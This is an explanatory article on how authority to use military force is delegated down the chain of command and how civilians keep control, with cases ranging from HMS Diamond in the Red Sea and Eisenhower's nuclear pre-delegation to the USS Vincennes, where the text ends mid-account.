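# Delegated authority to use force and civilian control of war

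## What engagement authority is and why speed pushes it down the chain of command

Engagement authority is the power to decide that armed forces may attack a particular target. In a democracy, that power starts with elected leaders. Civilian control of the military means that those leaders and the people they appoint, rather than officers, decide whether the state uses force and for what ends. No president or minister can make every decision to fire, so leaders delegate some of them to commanders, often long before anyone knows what the target will be. Armed forces have always worked this way to some degree. Because of faster weapons, larger attacks and, more recently, software that finds targets, leaders can make fewer of these decisions themselves, and it is harder to tell which ones they still make.

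The decision to use force can fall to an officer aboard a single warship. On the night of 27 January 2024, the British destroyer HMS Diamond was in the Gulf of Aden, protecting merchant ships from the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls the most populous parts of Yemen. Its sensors picked up a drone heading out from land. A sailor tracked it, and the air warfare team concluded that it was a threat. According to the Royal Navy's *Diamond downs drone number nine in her third action* (2024), the decision to fire fell to the ship's air warfare officer, Lieutenant Commander Lee Funnell, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone asked London first. Funnell launched a Sea Viper missile, which hit the drone seconds later.

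Earlier the same week, a decision to use force had come from the top of the chain of command. On 23 January, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told the House of Commons that the Royal Air Force had struck Houthi targets in Yemen overnight "at my order" (Parallel Parliament, *Action Against Houthi Maritime Attacks*, 2024).

### From the prime minister to the operations room

A British prime minister can commit forces alone under the royal prerogative (the powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name). But prime ministers normally act with the agreement of Cabinet colleagues, and sometimes after a debate in Parliament, according to *JDP 3-46* (2018), the UK Ministry of Defence's manual on legal support to operations. The decision to begin using force is called the resort to force, and it is distinct from decisions about how to fight.

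The defence secretary comes next. *Decision-making within government*, from the Iraq Inquiry into Britain's part in the 2003 invasion, describes the defence secretary as setting the constraints on the use of force and answering to Parliament for everything the armed forces do. Ministers settle the rules of engagement after taking legal advice. The Chief of the Defence Staff, the country's most senior officer, issues them in a directive to the Chief of Joint Operations at a headquarters in Britain, who turns it into a mission directive for the task force commander in the theatre. Below the task force commander are the ship's captain and, in the operations room, the air warfare officer.

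Anyone on that list could in principle have been the one to decide whether to shoot at Diamond's drone. The UK Ministry of Defence explains that two documents passed down the chain of command, the rules of engagement and the targeting directive, establish who may approve a target, whether that person may delegate that authority, and how far down it may go.

The route also determines how much scrutiny a target gets. For planned strikes, the ministry prefers a formal process with a clearance board that includes at least a targeting specialist, a legal adviser and a policy adviser. Forces in a combat engagement may skip both the board and the formal estimate of civilian harm, though they must still take precautions such as verifying the target. Moving a decision down to a ship or a platoon therefore removes the lawyer and the policy adviser from it as well as the minister.

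### The terms

American doctrine splits the decision to fire into smaller powers. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), identification authority is the power to classify an unknown contact as, say, friendly or hostile. Commit authority is the power to get ready, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile battery to track. Neither includes permission to shoot. That takes engagement authority, which belongs to the joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation. The joint force commander normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, who may delegate it again to regional and sector commanders. (The wording comes from the 2017 edition; the Joint Chiefs reissued the manual in April 2023.)

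Rules of engagement are orders stating when, against whom and with what limits a force may fire. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for American military lawyers, lists among their purposes carrying guidance from the president and the secretary of defense to deployed units. Part of their content is therefore political, even though officers issue them. American forces also keep a right of self-defence whatever else their orders contain, so not every permission to shoot comes from the rules. Under British doctrine, individual self-defence rests on necessity and reasonableness, while the defence of others also depends on the rules of engagement. This distinction matters for Diamond because a warship guarding merchant vessels is largely defending others.

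Pre-delegation is permission granted in advance for a lower level of command to use force without asking again if stated conditions are met. Peter Feaver and Kenneth Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), trace its modern form to nuclear planning but note that the practice is ancient. Before long-distance communication, naval captains sailed with written orders stating what their governments expected of them while they were out of contact.

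A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a person stops it. The protection a human on the loop provides depends on how fast that person can react. If a gun fires two seconds after classifying a target and its supervisor needs six seconds to read the screen, the supervisor can stop the next burst but not the first. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that any action a system completes before a human can intervene was in practice taken without authority, and that the commander answers for the consequence but "never owned the decision".

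### Two ways tempo moves authority down

Tempo is the rate at which attacks arrive or forces strike targets, and it determines how much time is left for each decision. A high tempo pushes authority down the chain of command in two ways, which need different remedies.

The first is a race. A request to fire has to go up the chain and come back before the last useful moment to shoot. Let T be the time between first detection and that moment. A given level of command can hold the decision only if

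sensing + reporting up + deciding + transmitting the order back ≤ T.

Take an invented case. A ship detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres per second, and must fire before it comes within 10 kilometres. The missile covers the 15 kilometres between in 60 seconds, so T is 60 seconds. Suppose the delays at each level are these:

| Who decides | Sensing | Reporting up | Deciding | Transmitting back | Total |
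|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare officer on the ship | 20 s | 0 s | 10 s | 0 s | 30 s |
| Task force commander ashore | 20 s | 30 s | 30 s | 20 s | 100 s |
| Defence minister | 20 s | 240 s | 300 s | 120 s | 680 s |

Only the officer on the ship can decide in time. The task force commander would be 40 seconds late, and the minister more than ten minutes late. If the missile were instead a drone detected at 50 kilometres and flying at 50 metres per second, it would take 800 seconds to reach the 10-kilometre line. The minister could then decide with two minutes to spare, even through the same chain.

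"There is no time to ask" is therefore a claim about particular numbers that can be checked. Better radar lengthens T. Better communications shorten the second and fourth terms but not the third. If the enemy cuts the line, the reporting time becomes infinite, and the chain of command cannot answer in time even if the attack is slow. That is one reason Feaver and Geers list surprise as well as speed as a cause of pre-delegation. Their third cause is specialised technology that few people are trained to use. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* reported that American destroyer crews in the Red Sea often had only seconds to decide whether to engage. Interception times for ballistic missiles raise the same problem on a national scale.

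The second effect comes from volume, and it appears even when no single target is urgent. In an air campaign against fixed targets such as depots and bridges, a minister might insist on approving each target personally. At six minutes per file and two hours a day, the minister can review 20 targets a day. If the military staff, helped by new software, begins to nominate 200, the backlog grows by 180 files a day, even with perfect communications.

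The minister can accept fewer strikes, approve categories of target and leave the individual decisions to officers, or go on signing all 200 at 36 seconds each. The last option is the most deceptive, because the minister's name is on every approval but whoever prepared the files has made the actual judgement. A faster data link does not help, because the limit is the minister's attention. More approvers would help, but a government has only one defence minister, so the others would be deputies, and using them already moves authority down the chain.

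A high volume of attacks also degrades the judgement of people at the bottom of the chain of command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a commander facing many air attacks at once may have to rely on less certain identification, and run a greater risk of hitting friendly aircraft, to stop one attacker from getting through.

Officers would want much engagement authority held at low levels even if speed didn't require it. Western forces teach mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and trusts subordinates to choose the means. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes it as delegation by design, meant for complex and time-sensitive decisions. Feaver and Geers quote Dave Deptula, a retired American general, whose advice was to "delegate engagement authority to the lowest possible level". A Marine Corps Association article (2025) criticizes the Marines' current way of delegating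 authority as too slow and too dependent on communications. These are respectable arguments about effectiveness, but they are also preferences, so a civilian who is told that speed compels delegation should ask for the figures in the table.

Keeping authority at a high level also has drawbacks. Just Security's *Changes to Rules of Engagement Approval Levels and Civilian Casualties* describes troops who come under fire from a warehouse when only a distant coalition commander may approve shelling a building. The local commander has no time to ask, so he orders an infantry assault instead. The assault is lawful and within his own powers, but it may kill more soldiers and more civilians than the shells would have. On the other hand, senior headquarters have far more drones and intelligence staff to find out whether families are in the building. An infantry company may have one small hand-launched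 drone, or none. Moving the decision to another level changes what the decision-maker knows, and may raise or lower civilian deaths, depending on the case.

### What civilians control before, during and after

Political leaders can control a use of force by setting the conditions beforehand, making the decision at the time, or reviewing the action afterwards and changing the conditions. Sunak made the decision to strike Yemen at the time, but leaders could control Diamond's shot at the drone only by setting conditions beforehand and reviewing it afterwards.

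Ministers routinely set the conditions under which commanders can act. In January 2025 John Healey, as defence secretary, told the Commons that he had changed the navy's rules of engagement so that warships could get closer to the Yantar, a Russian survey ship that the Russian navy is thought to use for gathering intelligence. This changed what the warships' captains could do without asking him. Kate Tringham reported his statement in *UK steps up CUI protection as Russian spy ship enters UK waters*, and Forces News carried similar remarks from him that November.

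Suppose a minister pre-delegates authority by signing a rule that lets a ship shoot down any uncrewed aircraft that has come from a named stretch of hostile coast, is within 20 kilometres of an escorted vessel and is closing on it. If officers apply the rule honestly, each shot carries out a political decision the minister made weeks earlier. But the minister can no longer notice that a particular drone fits the rule yet belongs to a neighbouring state and is looking for shipwrecked sailors. Civilians keep their authority over the general policy but lose the chance to weigh facts that their conditions left out. Feaver and Geers make the legal version of this argument. They say the advance instructions stand in for the order the president would have given, so commanders get conditional power in practice while elected leaders keep legal authority and can take back control once they are in contact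 again.

The argument holds only if the conditions and the review both work. Conditions fail when they are vague. "Fire on threatening aircraft" leaves the officer to decide what counts as a threat, which is the political question the conditions were meant to settle. Feaver and Geers admit that nobody can foresee every scenario well enough to write exact terms, so a usable grant of authority needs some room for interpretation. They also warn that politicians and officers can gradually come to disagree about what the doctrine permits and discover this in a crisis.

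Review fails when nobody conducts it, or when the people entitled to judge cannot see the conditions under which force was authorised. British commanders must record their decisions and the reasons for them, and a use-of-force incident triggers a review in the theatre. But the military headquarters that runs overseas operations defines such an incident as one in which munitions are known or believed to have killed or injured someone, so destroying an uncrewed drone over the sea triggers no review. Parliament is in a weaker position. It learned of the first strikes on Yemen only after they had happened, when Sunak (2024), in *PM statement on defending the UK and its allies*, justified them as self-defence. When an MP asked what had changed under Healey's new rules for the navy, Al Carns, a junior defence minister, replied that he could not disclose the detail for reasons of national security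 (Parallel Parliament, *Navy*, 2025). MPs can therefore learn that an officer fired and that a minister had set conditions, but cannot check whether the officer met them.

Delegating engagement authority matters for democratic legitimacy. A decision to use force has this legitimacy because accountable representatives made it, can explain it and can lose office for it. Voters cannot remove an air warfare officer, but they can remove the government that wrote the officer's rules, provided they have some idea what those rules allowed.

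Review also helps more with some weapons than with others. Ships in the Red Sea shot at drones week after week, so a lesson from one engagement could change the rules for the next. A mistaken nuclear launch would leave no chance to apply the lesson, which is why nuclear planners wanted weapons that would always fire on a proper order and never without one. Pre-delegation makes it harder to ensure that weapons never fire without a proper order. Feaver and Geers note that a commander who can act while cut off must hold everything needed to issue a valid order, so people further down the chain cannot tell an unauthorised order from a genuine one.

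### Three theories of civilian control

Scholars disagree about how far civilians should be involved in these decisions. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued for what he called objective control, in which politicians choose the ends and leave professional matters to officers. He argued that officers with that autonomy stay out of politics and obey, while civilians who meddle in military technique erode the professionalism that keeps the army obedient. On this view, Funnell's decision is not troubling, because shooting down a drone is professional work and the minister's task ended with the policy of protecting shipping.

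Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) disputes the dividing line between political and military decisions. Cohen studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, and found that they questioned their generals relentlessly, often about details. He called this an unequal dialogue, in which both sides speak bluntly and the civilian has the last word. He favours it because small military choices can have large political effects, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones will. American air defence doctrine is partly consistent with this view. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow a commander to delegate the power to prepare an engagement while keeping the power to fire at a higher level, to prevent a lower command from escalating a conflict by accident.

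Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) offers a different account, based on the economists' model of a principal who hires an agent. Civilians are the principals, and officers are agents who know more about the work and may want to do it differently. Civilians choose how closely to monitor, which takes time and expertise. Officers choose whether to do what the civilians asked ("working") or follow their own preferences ("shirking", which in Feaver's sense can be energetic and well meant). Light monitoring is enough when the two sides' preferences coincide. When they diverge, an officer will tend to comply if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty outweighs the gain from shirking.

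Speed affects the three models of civilian control differently. It barely changes Huntington's, because he wanted officers to make operational decisions anyway. Cohen's is harder to apply, since a leader cannot question an air warfare officer in the 60 seconds before a missile arrives. The leader has to do the questioning earlier, while the rules are being drafted and during exercises, and a minister who signs the rules without reading them gives up the only chance to do so. For Feaver, speed rules out monitoring during the act, so control depends entirely on detection afterwards. In his terms, a secret rule is a contract that the public, the ultimate principal, cannot enforce, because no outsider can compare the rule with the shot.

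### Human control and civilian control

Human control of a decision to fire is different from civilian control, though debates about military AI usually focus on whether a human made the decision. In the case of Diamond's drone, the decision was under full human control because an officer looked at the evidence and chose to fire, but no civilian took part at that moment. Civilians could also control an automatic gun without anyone approving individual shots. A government could approve the exact criteria for firing, confine the gun to a fixed patch of sea, set an end date and inspect its logs every week. Ministers might then know more about what the gun was doing than they know about what many human gunners do.

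A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a person to decide on. It can weaken both kinds of control without changing the formal chain of command. The person who approves may accept the machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias, and the person who set the conditions may not have set the ones that matter. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that a state can keep a human in the loop and still lack control if an outside supplier in effect determines the options on the screen or the limits on the model's behaviour. It says the state should control, among other things, when a model is upgraded, what it refuses to do and what it logs. Changing any of these could alter which targets an officer sees, even if no minister changes the rules of engagement. Where software advises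 leaders on whether to go to war, the same influence extends to that decision.

The answers to five questions show who controls a grant of engagement authority, whether a general, a lieutenant commander or a supervised machine decides whether to use force. For HMS Diamond, the answers are as follows.

1. Who granted the authority? By British doctrine, ministers did, through the Chief of the Defence Staff's directive and the commanders below.
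2. Who could fire? The air warfare officer.
3. Under what conditions? The navy's account establishes only that the team had judged the drone a threat; the rules behind that judgement are secret.
4. Until when? The navy gave no end date.
5. Who could find out and revoke it? The chain of command could, from the ship's records, and the defence secretary could have changed the rules the next morning. The public got a news story three days later, with the missile's acceleration in it and nothing about the officer's orders.

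## Eisenhower's advance authorisation to use nuclear weapons

Between 1956 and 1960, President Dwight Eisenhower gave a few senior American officers permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them no time or means to ask him. Historians can now follow much of the drafting meeting by meeting, although government censors still withhold parts of the text.

The authorisation loosened a control that was barely ten years old. Harry Truman had kept atomic bombs with a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, rather than the armed forces. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, defence officials pressed him to give the military custody of the bombs. Truman refused, telling the officials "this isn't a military weapon". Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, takes the exchange from the diary of the commission's chairman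 and traces today's system of presidential control back to Truman.

Custody shifted toward the military over the next decade. In December 1958 Eisenhower approved a plan to disperse weapons more widely, with military commanders holding them as the commission's agents, although he told the same meeting that he sensed an "increasing lack of control". Once officers held the weapons, the main remaining civilian safeguard was the rule that only the president could order their use.

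### A permission that grew

Eisenhower's first advance authorisation covered air defence. In April 1956 he approved the use of atomic weapons against aircraft attacking the United States, its territories or the coastal zones in which approaching aircraft must identify themselves. Detailed procedures followed that December. The case for delegation was strongest for air defence because an air defence missile is useful only for the short time a bomber is within range, and its warhead would explode mainly over the United States or Canada. Feaver and Geers think such an explosion would be less likely to widen a war than one on enemy soil.

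On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorisation. According to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 review by James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, it also covered attacks on the United States from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad by the Soviet Union, China or their allies, and nuclear attack on the continental United States. A draft from that February, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (1957), summarised in The President and the Bomb, limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

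The 1957 document could take effect only after the Defense Department wrote instructions, the State Department agreed to them and Eisenhower approved them. This took more than two years. He approved orders to individual commanders in late 1959, and the last revision to the master text dates from May 1960.

### What the commanders could do

*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the heads of Strategic Air Command (which ran the air force's nuclear bombers and missiles), European Command and Atlantic Command among the officers who had advance authority to use nuclear weapons. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven officers had this authority between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's. The defence secretary, a civilian, could also order retaliation for a nuclear attack if the president and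 his successors could not be reached, according to the National Security Archive (2001), the private research institute that won the documents' release.

The instructions listed the kinds of attack that qualified: a submarine missile attack on the United States, a nuclear attack on the United States, and a Soviet or Chinese attack on a major American force by bombing, strafing or missiles. A major Soviet or Chinese assault on foreign territory that such a force occupied also qualified. Minor clashes did not, because the attacker had to show an "evident intention" of making the American force militarily ineffective.

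The clearest account of what a commander could do in each case dates from 1964. McGeorge Bundy, Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, summarised rules that had changed little since Eisenhower in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). He described four emergencies:

| Emergency | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | What the commander could attack |
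|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or from space | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
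| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

An attack by bombers or missile submarines might have left too little time for the president to decide, even with a working telephone line. For retaliation, planners feared instead that the first bombs would kill the president or cut the lines to the forces, so a commander might have had hours to respond but no way to get the president's approval. Sturdier communications would have reduced the need for advance authority to retaliate, but not for advance authority to use nuclear weapons in air defence.

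Commanders had to use the most judgment when forces abroad were attacked. A commander had to decide whether the assault was major, and how long he could keep trying to call Washington before his own troops were lost. A conventional attack could be enough to justify a nuclear response. Burr points out that if Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American forces in West Germany using only conventional weapons, the head of European Command could have fired the first nuclear weapons of the war. Burr also notes that NATO already planned for early nuclear use in a major European war. Political leaders had therefore accepted early use as a policy, but a military commander might have decided that a particular war called for it.

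The authority was "effective only until it is possible" to communicate with the president or a successor, so it was meant to end without an order revoking it. Feaver and Geers doubt that the handover back to civilians would have gone smoothly in a fast-moving crisis. How much control a president could regain also depended on the weapon. The orders to Atlantic Command required its chief to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Nobody could recall a ballistic missile, so a president who re-established contact ten minutes after launch would have regained authority over only the remaining weapons.

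Those same orders contain a troubling rule under which a commander could treat a loss of communications as evidence of nuclear war. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* prints the text, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared. The commander had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible. However, censors have removed most of the surrounding procedure, which may have included other checks, and Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that the attack had happened.

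### Eisenhower's edits

Eisenhower did much of the narrowing of this authority himself. On 27 June 1958 he told officials that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a rapid response might require "greater delegation". The 1957 authorisation had allowed delegation down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. By December 1958 he did not want even the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe to have the power without specific presidential approval, according to the National Security Archive.

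Officials also looked for flaws in the wording. The draft of August 1958 defined an attack as a "major hostile assault", but Lay noticed that one of its examples was a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port. The draft let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country.

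Eisenhower raised similar cases on 19 December 1958, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. He asked whether a commander would decide, if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He cited the Panay, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the sort of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major attack. If Chinese bases threatened American forces, he was willing to hit the bases but not to drop big weapons on Chungking. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, assured him that the paper set out only principles and that each commander's orders would cover such contingencies. Eisenhower kept the paper to study and did not approve it that day.

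This is the kind of questioning that Cohen wants from civilian leaders, and Eisenhower did it while he could still change the terms. He continued in November 1959, when he wrote to Thomas Gates, Quarles's successor, that he had drafted parts of the instructions himself, and asked Gates to brief the commanders so that all were "of one mind" about them. The resulting order to Strategic Air Command, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, made the command's chief responsible for ensuring that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation".

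### Always, never and under civilian control

Peter Feaver describes nuclear command as an attempt to meet three conflicting demands. Weapons must always work when a legitimate order comes, even after a surprise attack. They must never go off by accident or without proper authority. And civilians must control them far more tightly than they control ordinary weapons.

Allowing more people to order a nuclear launch makes a reply to a surprise attack more likely, but it also raises the risk of a wrongful launch. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack has an even chance of stopping any one authorised person from giving the order, and that each such person has a one in a thousand chance every year of giving it wrongly. If only one person can give the order, the attack prevents a reply half the time. With seven people, it prevents a reply less than 1 per cent of the time, but the yearly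 risk of a wrongful order rises from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent, or nearly 7 per cent over ten years. This calculation treats the seven as independent, which real commanders facing the same false alarm would not be. It also leaves out civilian control, because a general's order could be correct in every respect and still be one that no elected leader had made.

Feaver and Geers defend pre-delegation mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. One is the legal line of succession, which runs from the vice-president through the Speaker of the House and the senior senator to the cabinet. A nuclear attack could kill many of them at once, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Another is to let command pass automatically from the president to the defence secretary and then to the highest-ranking officers. The Supreme Court might reject that arrangement, and if communications failed and recovered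 several times, more than one person might believe they were acting as president. Under pre-delegation the president writes the terms, can make them as narrow as he likes and keeps the legal authority. It also costs almost nothing compared with communications that could survive any attack.

Feaver and Geers accept that none of this removes the danger of an unauthorised order that looks genuine. A bomber or missile crew would receive the same order whether or not the commander had met the president's conditions. Under the legal argument, an order that met those conditions would be lawful, but the argument provides no way to stop one that did not.

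The system therefore depended on the commanders' integrity, and civilians had some reason to worry about how officers interpreted their instructions. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack he would destroy them on the ground. Under the rules as Bundy later summarised them, a commander could strike the Soviet Union itself only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. Robert McNamara, John F. Kennedy's defence secretary, also worried about honest mistakes. In January 1963 he argued that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest".

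Coded locks, known as permissive action links, offered a partial remedy. The lock keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, so a thief or rogue officer who gets hold of it cannot use it. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* dates Kennedy's order on locks for nuclear weapons in NATO to June 1962, and shows that the project received the highest national priority the following March. Feaver (2017) told senators in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* that members of Congress had pressed for the locks.

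Locking the weapons conflicted with delegating the authority to use them. If only the president's staff hold the codes, one strike on Washington could leave every locked weapon useless. If the commander has them too, he can act when cut off, but the lock restrains only the people below him. Feaver told the senators that the rules on who holds the codes matter more than the device, and that the people following the rules matter most. He warned that when superiors control units too tightly, the units tend to find workarounds that their superiors may not know about.

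### What later presidents did with it

Eisenhower's staff showed Kennedy the book of advance authorisations on 19 January 1961, the day before his inauguration. Bundy warned the new president that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban missile crises, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). McNamara, despite his doubts, recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions in March 1964.

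In 1968 Johnson's advisers found a serious fault in the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance. On 14 October Clark Clifford, the defence secretary, explained that if the United States came under attack and the president was dead or missing, the orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was small or accidental. They also called for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Clifford proposed that commanders should be able to make a limited response, against one country rather than both, and should answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous" (National Security Archive, *Notes of the Meeting*, 1968). Johnson approved the changes the next day.

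Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, asks why nobody had fixed this earlier, since McNamara had argued for years for more flexible war plans. Secrecy may be part of the answer, as Burr reports that even people writing top secret studies of how an attack might disrupt nuclear command could not freely discuss the advance authorisations. Bundy's 1964 summary had described retaliation only as a strategic attack on the Soviet Union, with no mention of China. Either the orders had changed since then, or the summary the president received had left China out.

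Ford put similar instructions into effect on 9 August 1974, the day he took office, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The later record is sparser. The government reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the delegated authority, but research by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, indicates that some delegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. The plan may have covered only part of the authority, or the government may not have carried it out.

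### Control by people who did not know

Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The secrecy was partly because John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that allied governments would learn of the instructions and try to restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil, or even expel American forces. The allies whose cities would have been closest to the fighting therefore had little chance to question the general terms, although the instructions required commanders to respect existing agreements with them.

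Congress knew little about the authorisation. Some members had a hint of it, because LeMay's successor, Thomas Power, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers say that presidents should publish delegations of their powers in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but never did so for nuclear weapons. A 1975 report to a House subcommittee (reproduced in The President and the Bomb as *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*) described the relevant directives as "highly classified and very closely held". Congress could still vote money, press for coded locks and question generals in closed session, but because it had not seen the rule, it could not debate whether an attack by conventional forces should let a general start a nuclear war.

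Voters' one chance to consider the matter came during the 1964 election campaign, when the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, made statements about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons. Johnson denied that any such authority existed, although he had renewed it six months earlier. On 22 September Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception. Bundy wrote his summary of the four emergencies the next day, but Johnson never corrected the record.

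The legal defence of pre-delegation is weakest on democratic legitimacy. An elected president had set the terms and could withdraw them, so civilian control existed inside the executive branch. But Goldwater had raised the issue in public, and voters chose between the candidates after hearing a false answer.

Some secrecy was defensible because, as Feaver and Geers point out, an enemy who knew exactly when the authority took effect could plan around it. But they also think that revealing some information strengthens deterrence. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do after a nuclear attack. The letters stay locked in a safe, but the public knows that they exist and that the prime minister decides what they say. American presidents could similarly have admitted that the authority existed, and that a civilian had set its conditions, without publishing the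 conditions.

Historians had written about the secret arrangement since the early 1980s, but the National Security Archive published the first official documents only in March 1998. The fuller instructions followed in 2001, eight years after the archive first requested them, and the notes of the 1968 meeting followed in 2012. All three presidents whose decisions the documents recorded were dead by 1998.

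### What is public now

According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the armed forces can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the US coast in about 15. Some analysts estimate that this would leave the president less than ten minutes to take in the warning and decide how to respond.

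The publicly known part of the system now allows for a quick decision by keeping the president within reach. A military aide carries communications equipment and a book of prepared options from which the president chooses. An elected civilian still makes the final decision, but the officers who write the options and explain the warning have great influence over it. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* argues that presidential authority can formally assure civilian control while dependence on military advice weakens it in practice.

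A president with sole authority to use nuclear weapons can still delegate it, as Eisenhower did when he authorised his commanders. In 1998 the White House refused to discuss the matter, but unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of pre-delegation still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). The public record does not show whether any survive, as Burr wrote in 2012 and Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017, in a study that uses the nuclear history to think about delegation in cyber operations.

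American commitments on human control are more open. Feaver told the Senate that engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence decades ago, but that every generation of strategic leaders had thought this foolhardy. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These commitments rule out a machine that launches weapons on its own, though software may still shape the warnings and advice a president receives. The joint statement did not specify which human must decide, so a general acting alone under Eisenhower's instructions would have satisfied it.

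## Missile defence from the USS Vincennes to Golden Dome

Eisenhower first delegated authority to use nuclear weapons for air defence, where commanders have as little time to decide with conventional weapons as with nuclear ones. By the time a radar detects a fast-moving object, someone has already chosen what the system will treat as a threat and whether it may fire without human approval.

### Setting the system before an attack

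An air defence computer keeps a track (a numbered symbol with a course, speed and height) for every object its radar follows. The crew can label an unidentified object as unknown or presume it is hostile. In 1988, an operator on the American cruiser USS Vincennes marked an aircraft leaving the Iranian coast "unknown-assumed enemy", according to the official American inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988). He was following an instruction that is censored in the public version of the report. On Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, software does much of the sorting by comparing how an object moves with stored criteria for each kind of threat. Wider criteria identify more attackers but also cause the software to mistake more friendly aircraft for threats.

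The crew also defines an area by setting the distances at which it will warn an aircraft, point a fire-control radar at it and shoot. Shooting early leaves time for a second missile if the first misses, but less time to identify the aircraft.

Commanders then set a weapons control status, which determines what a crew must know about a target's identity before firing. In American doctrine, "weapons free" lets a crew fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. A commander can therefore change whether a crew may fire at an unidentified aircraft, even when the evidence about the aircraft stays the same.

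The last setting is the mode. John Hawley, a psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explained for the think tank CNAS (2017) that the system has a semi-automatic mode, which keeps a person in the loop, and an automatic mode, which puts a person on the loop. Crews can also combine settings. One of the Vincennes's rapid-fire guns, for example, was in automatic mode that day with "hold fire" switched on.

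Public argument tends to be about the mode. The two best-documented failures had more to do with the labels.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. A missile from the Vincennes hit the airliner seven minutes and eight seconds after the ship's radar first detected it, killing all 290 people aboard.

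The captain, Will Rogers, had the authority to fire. The United States had revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf after an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that captains did not have to be shot at before they could fire. Rogers nevertheless asked his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, to concur. Less agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first.

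Admiral Less's agreement was a weak check because he was on a ship in Bahrain without a usable live data link and had only the Vincennes crew's description of the target. Twelve minutes earlier, when the crew asked to fire on the gunboats, he had at least asked them to verify that the boats were not leaving.

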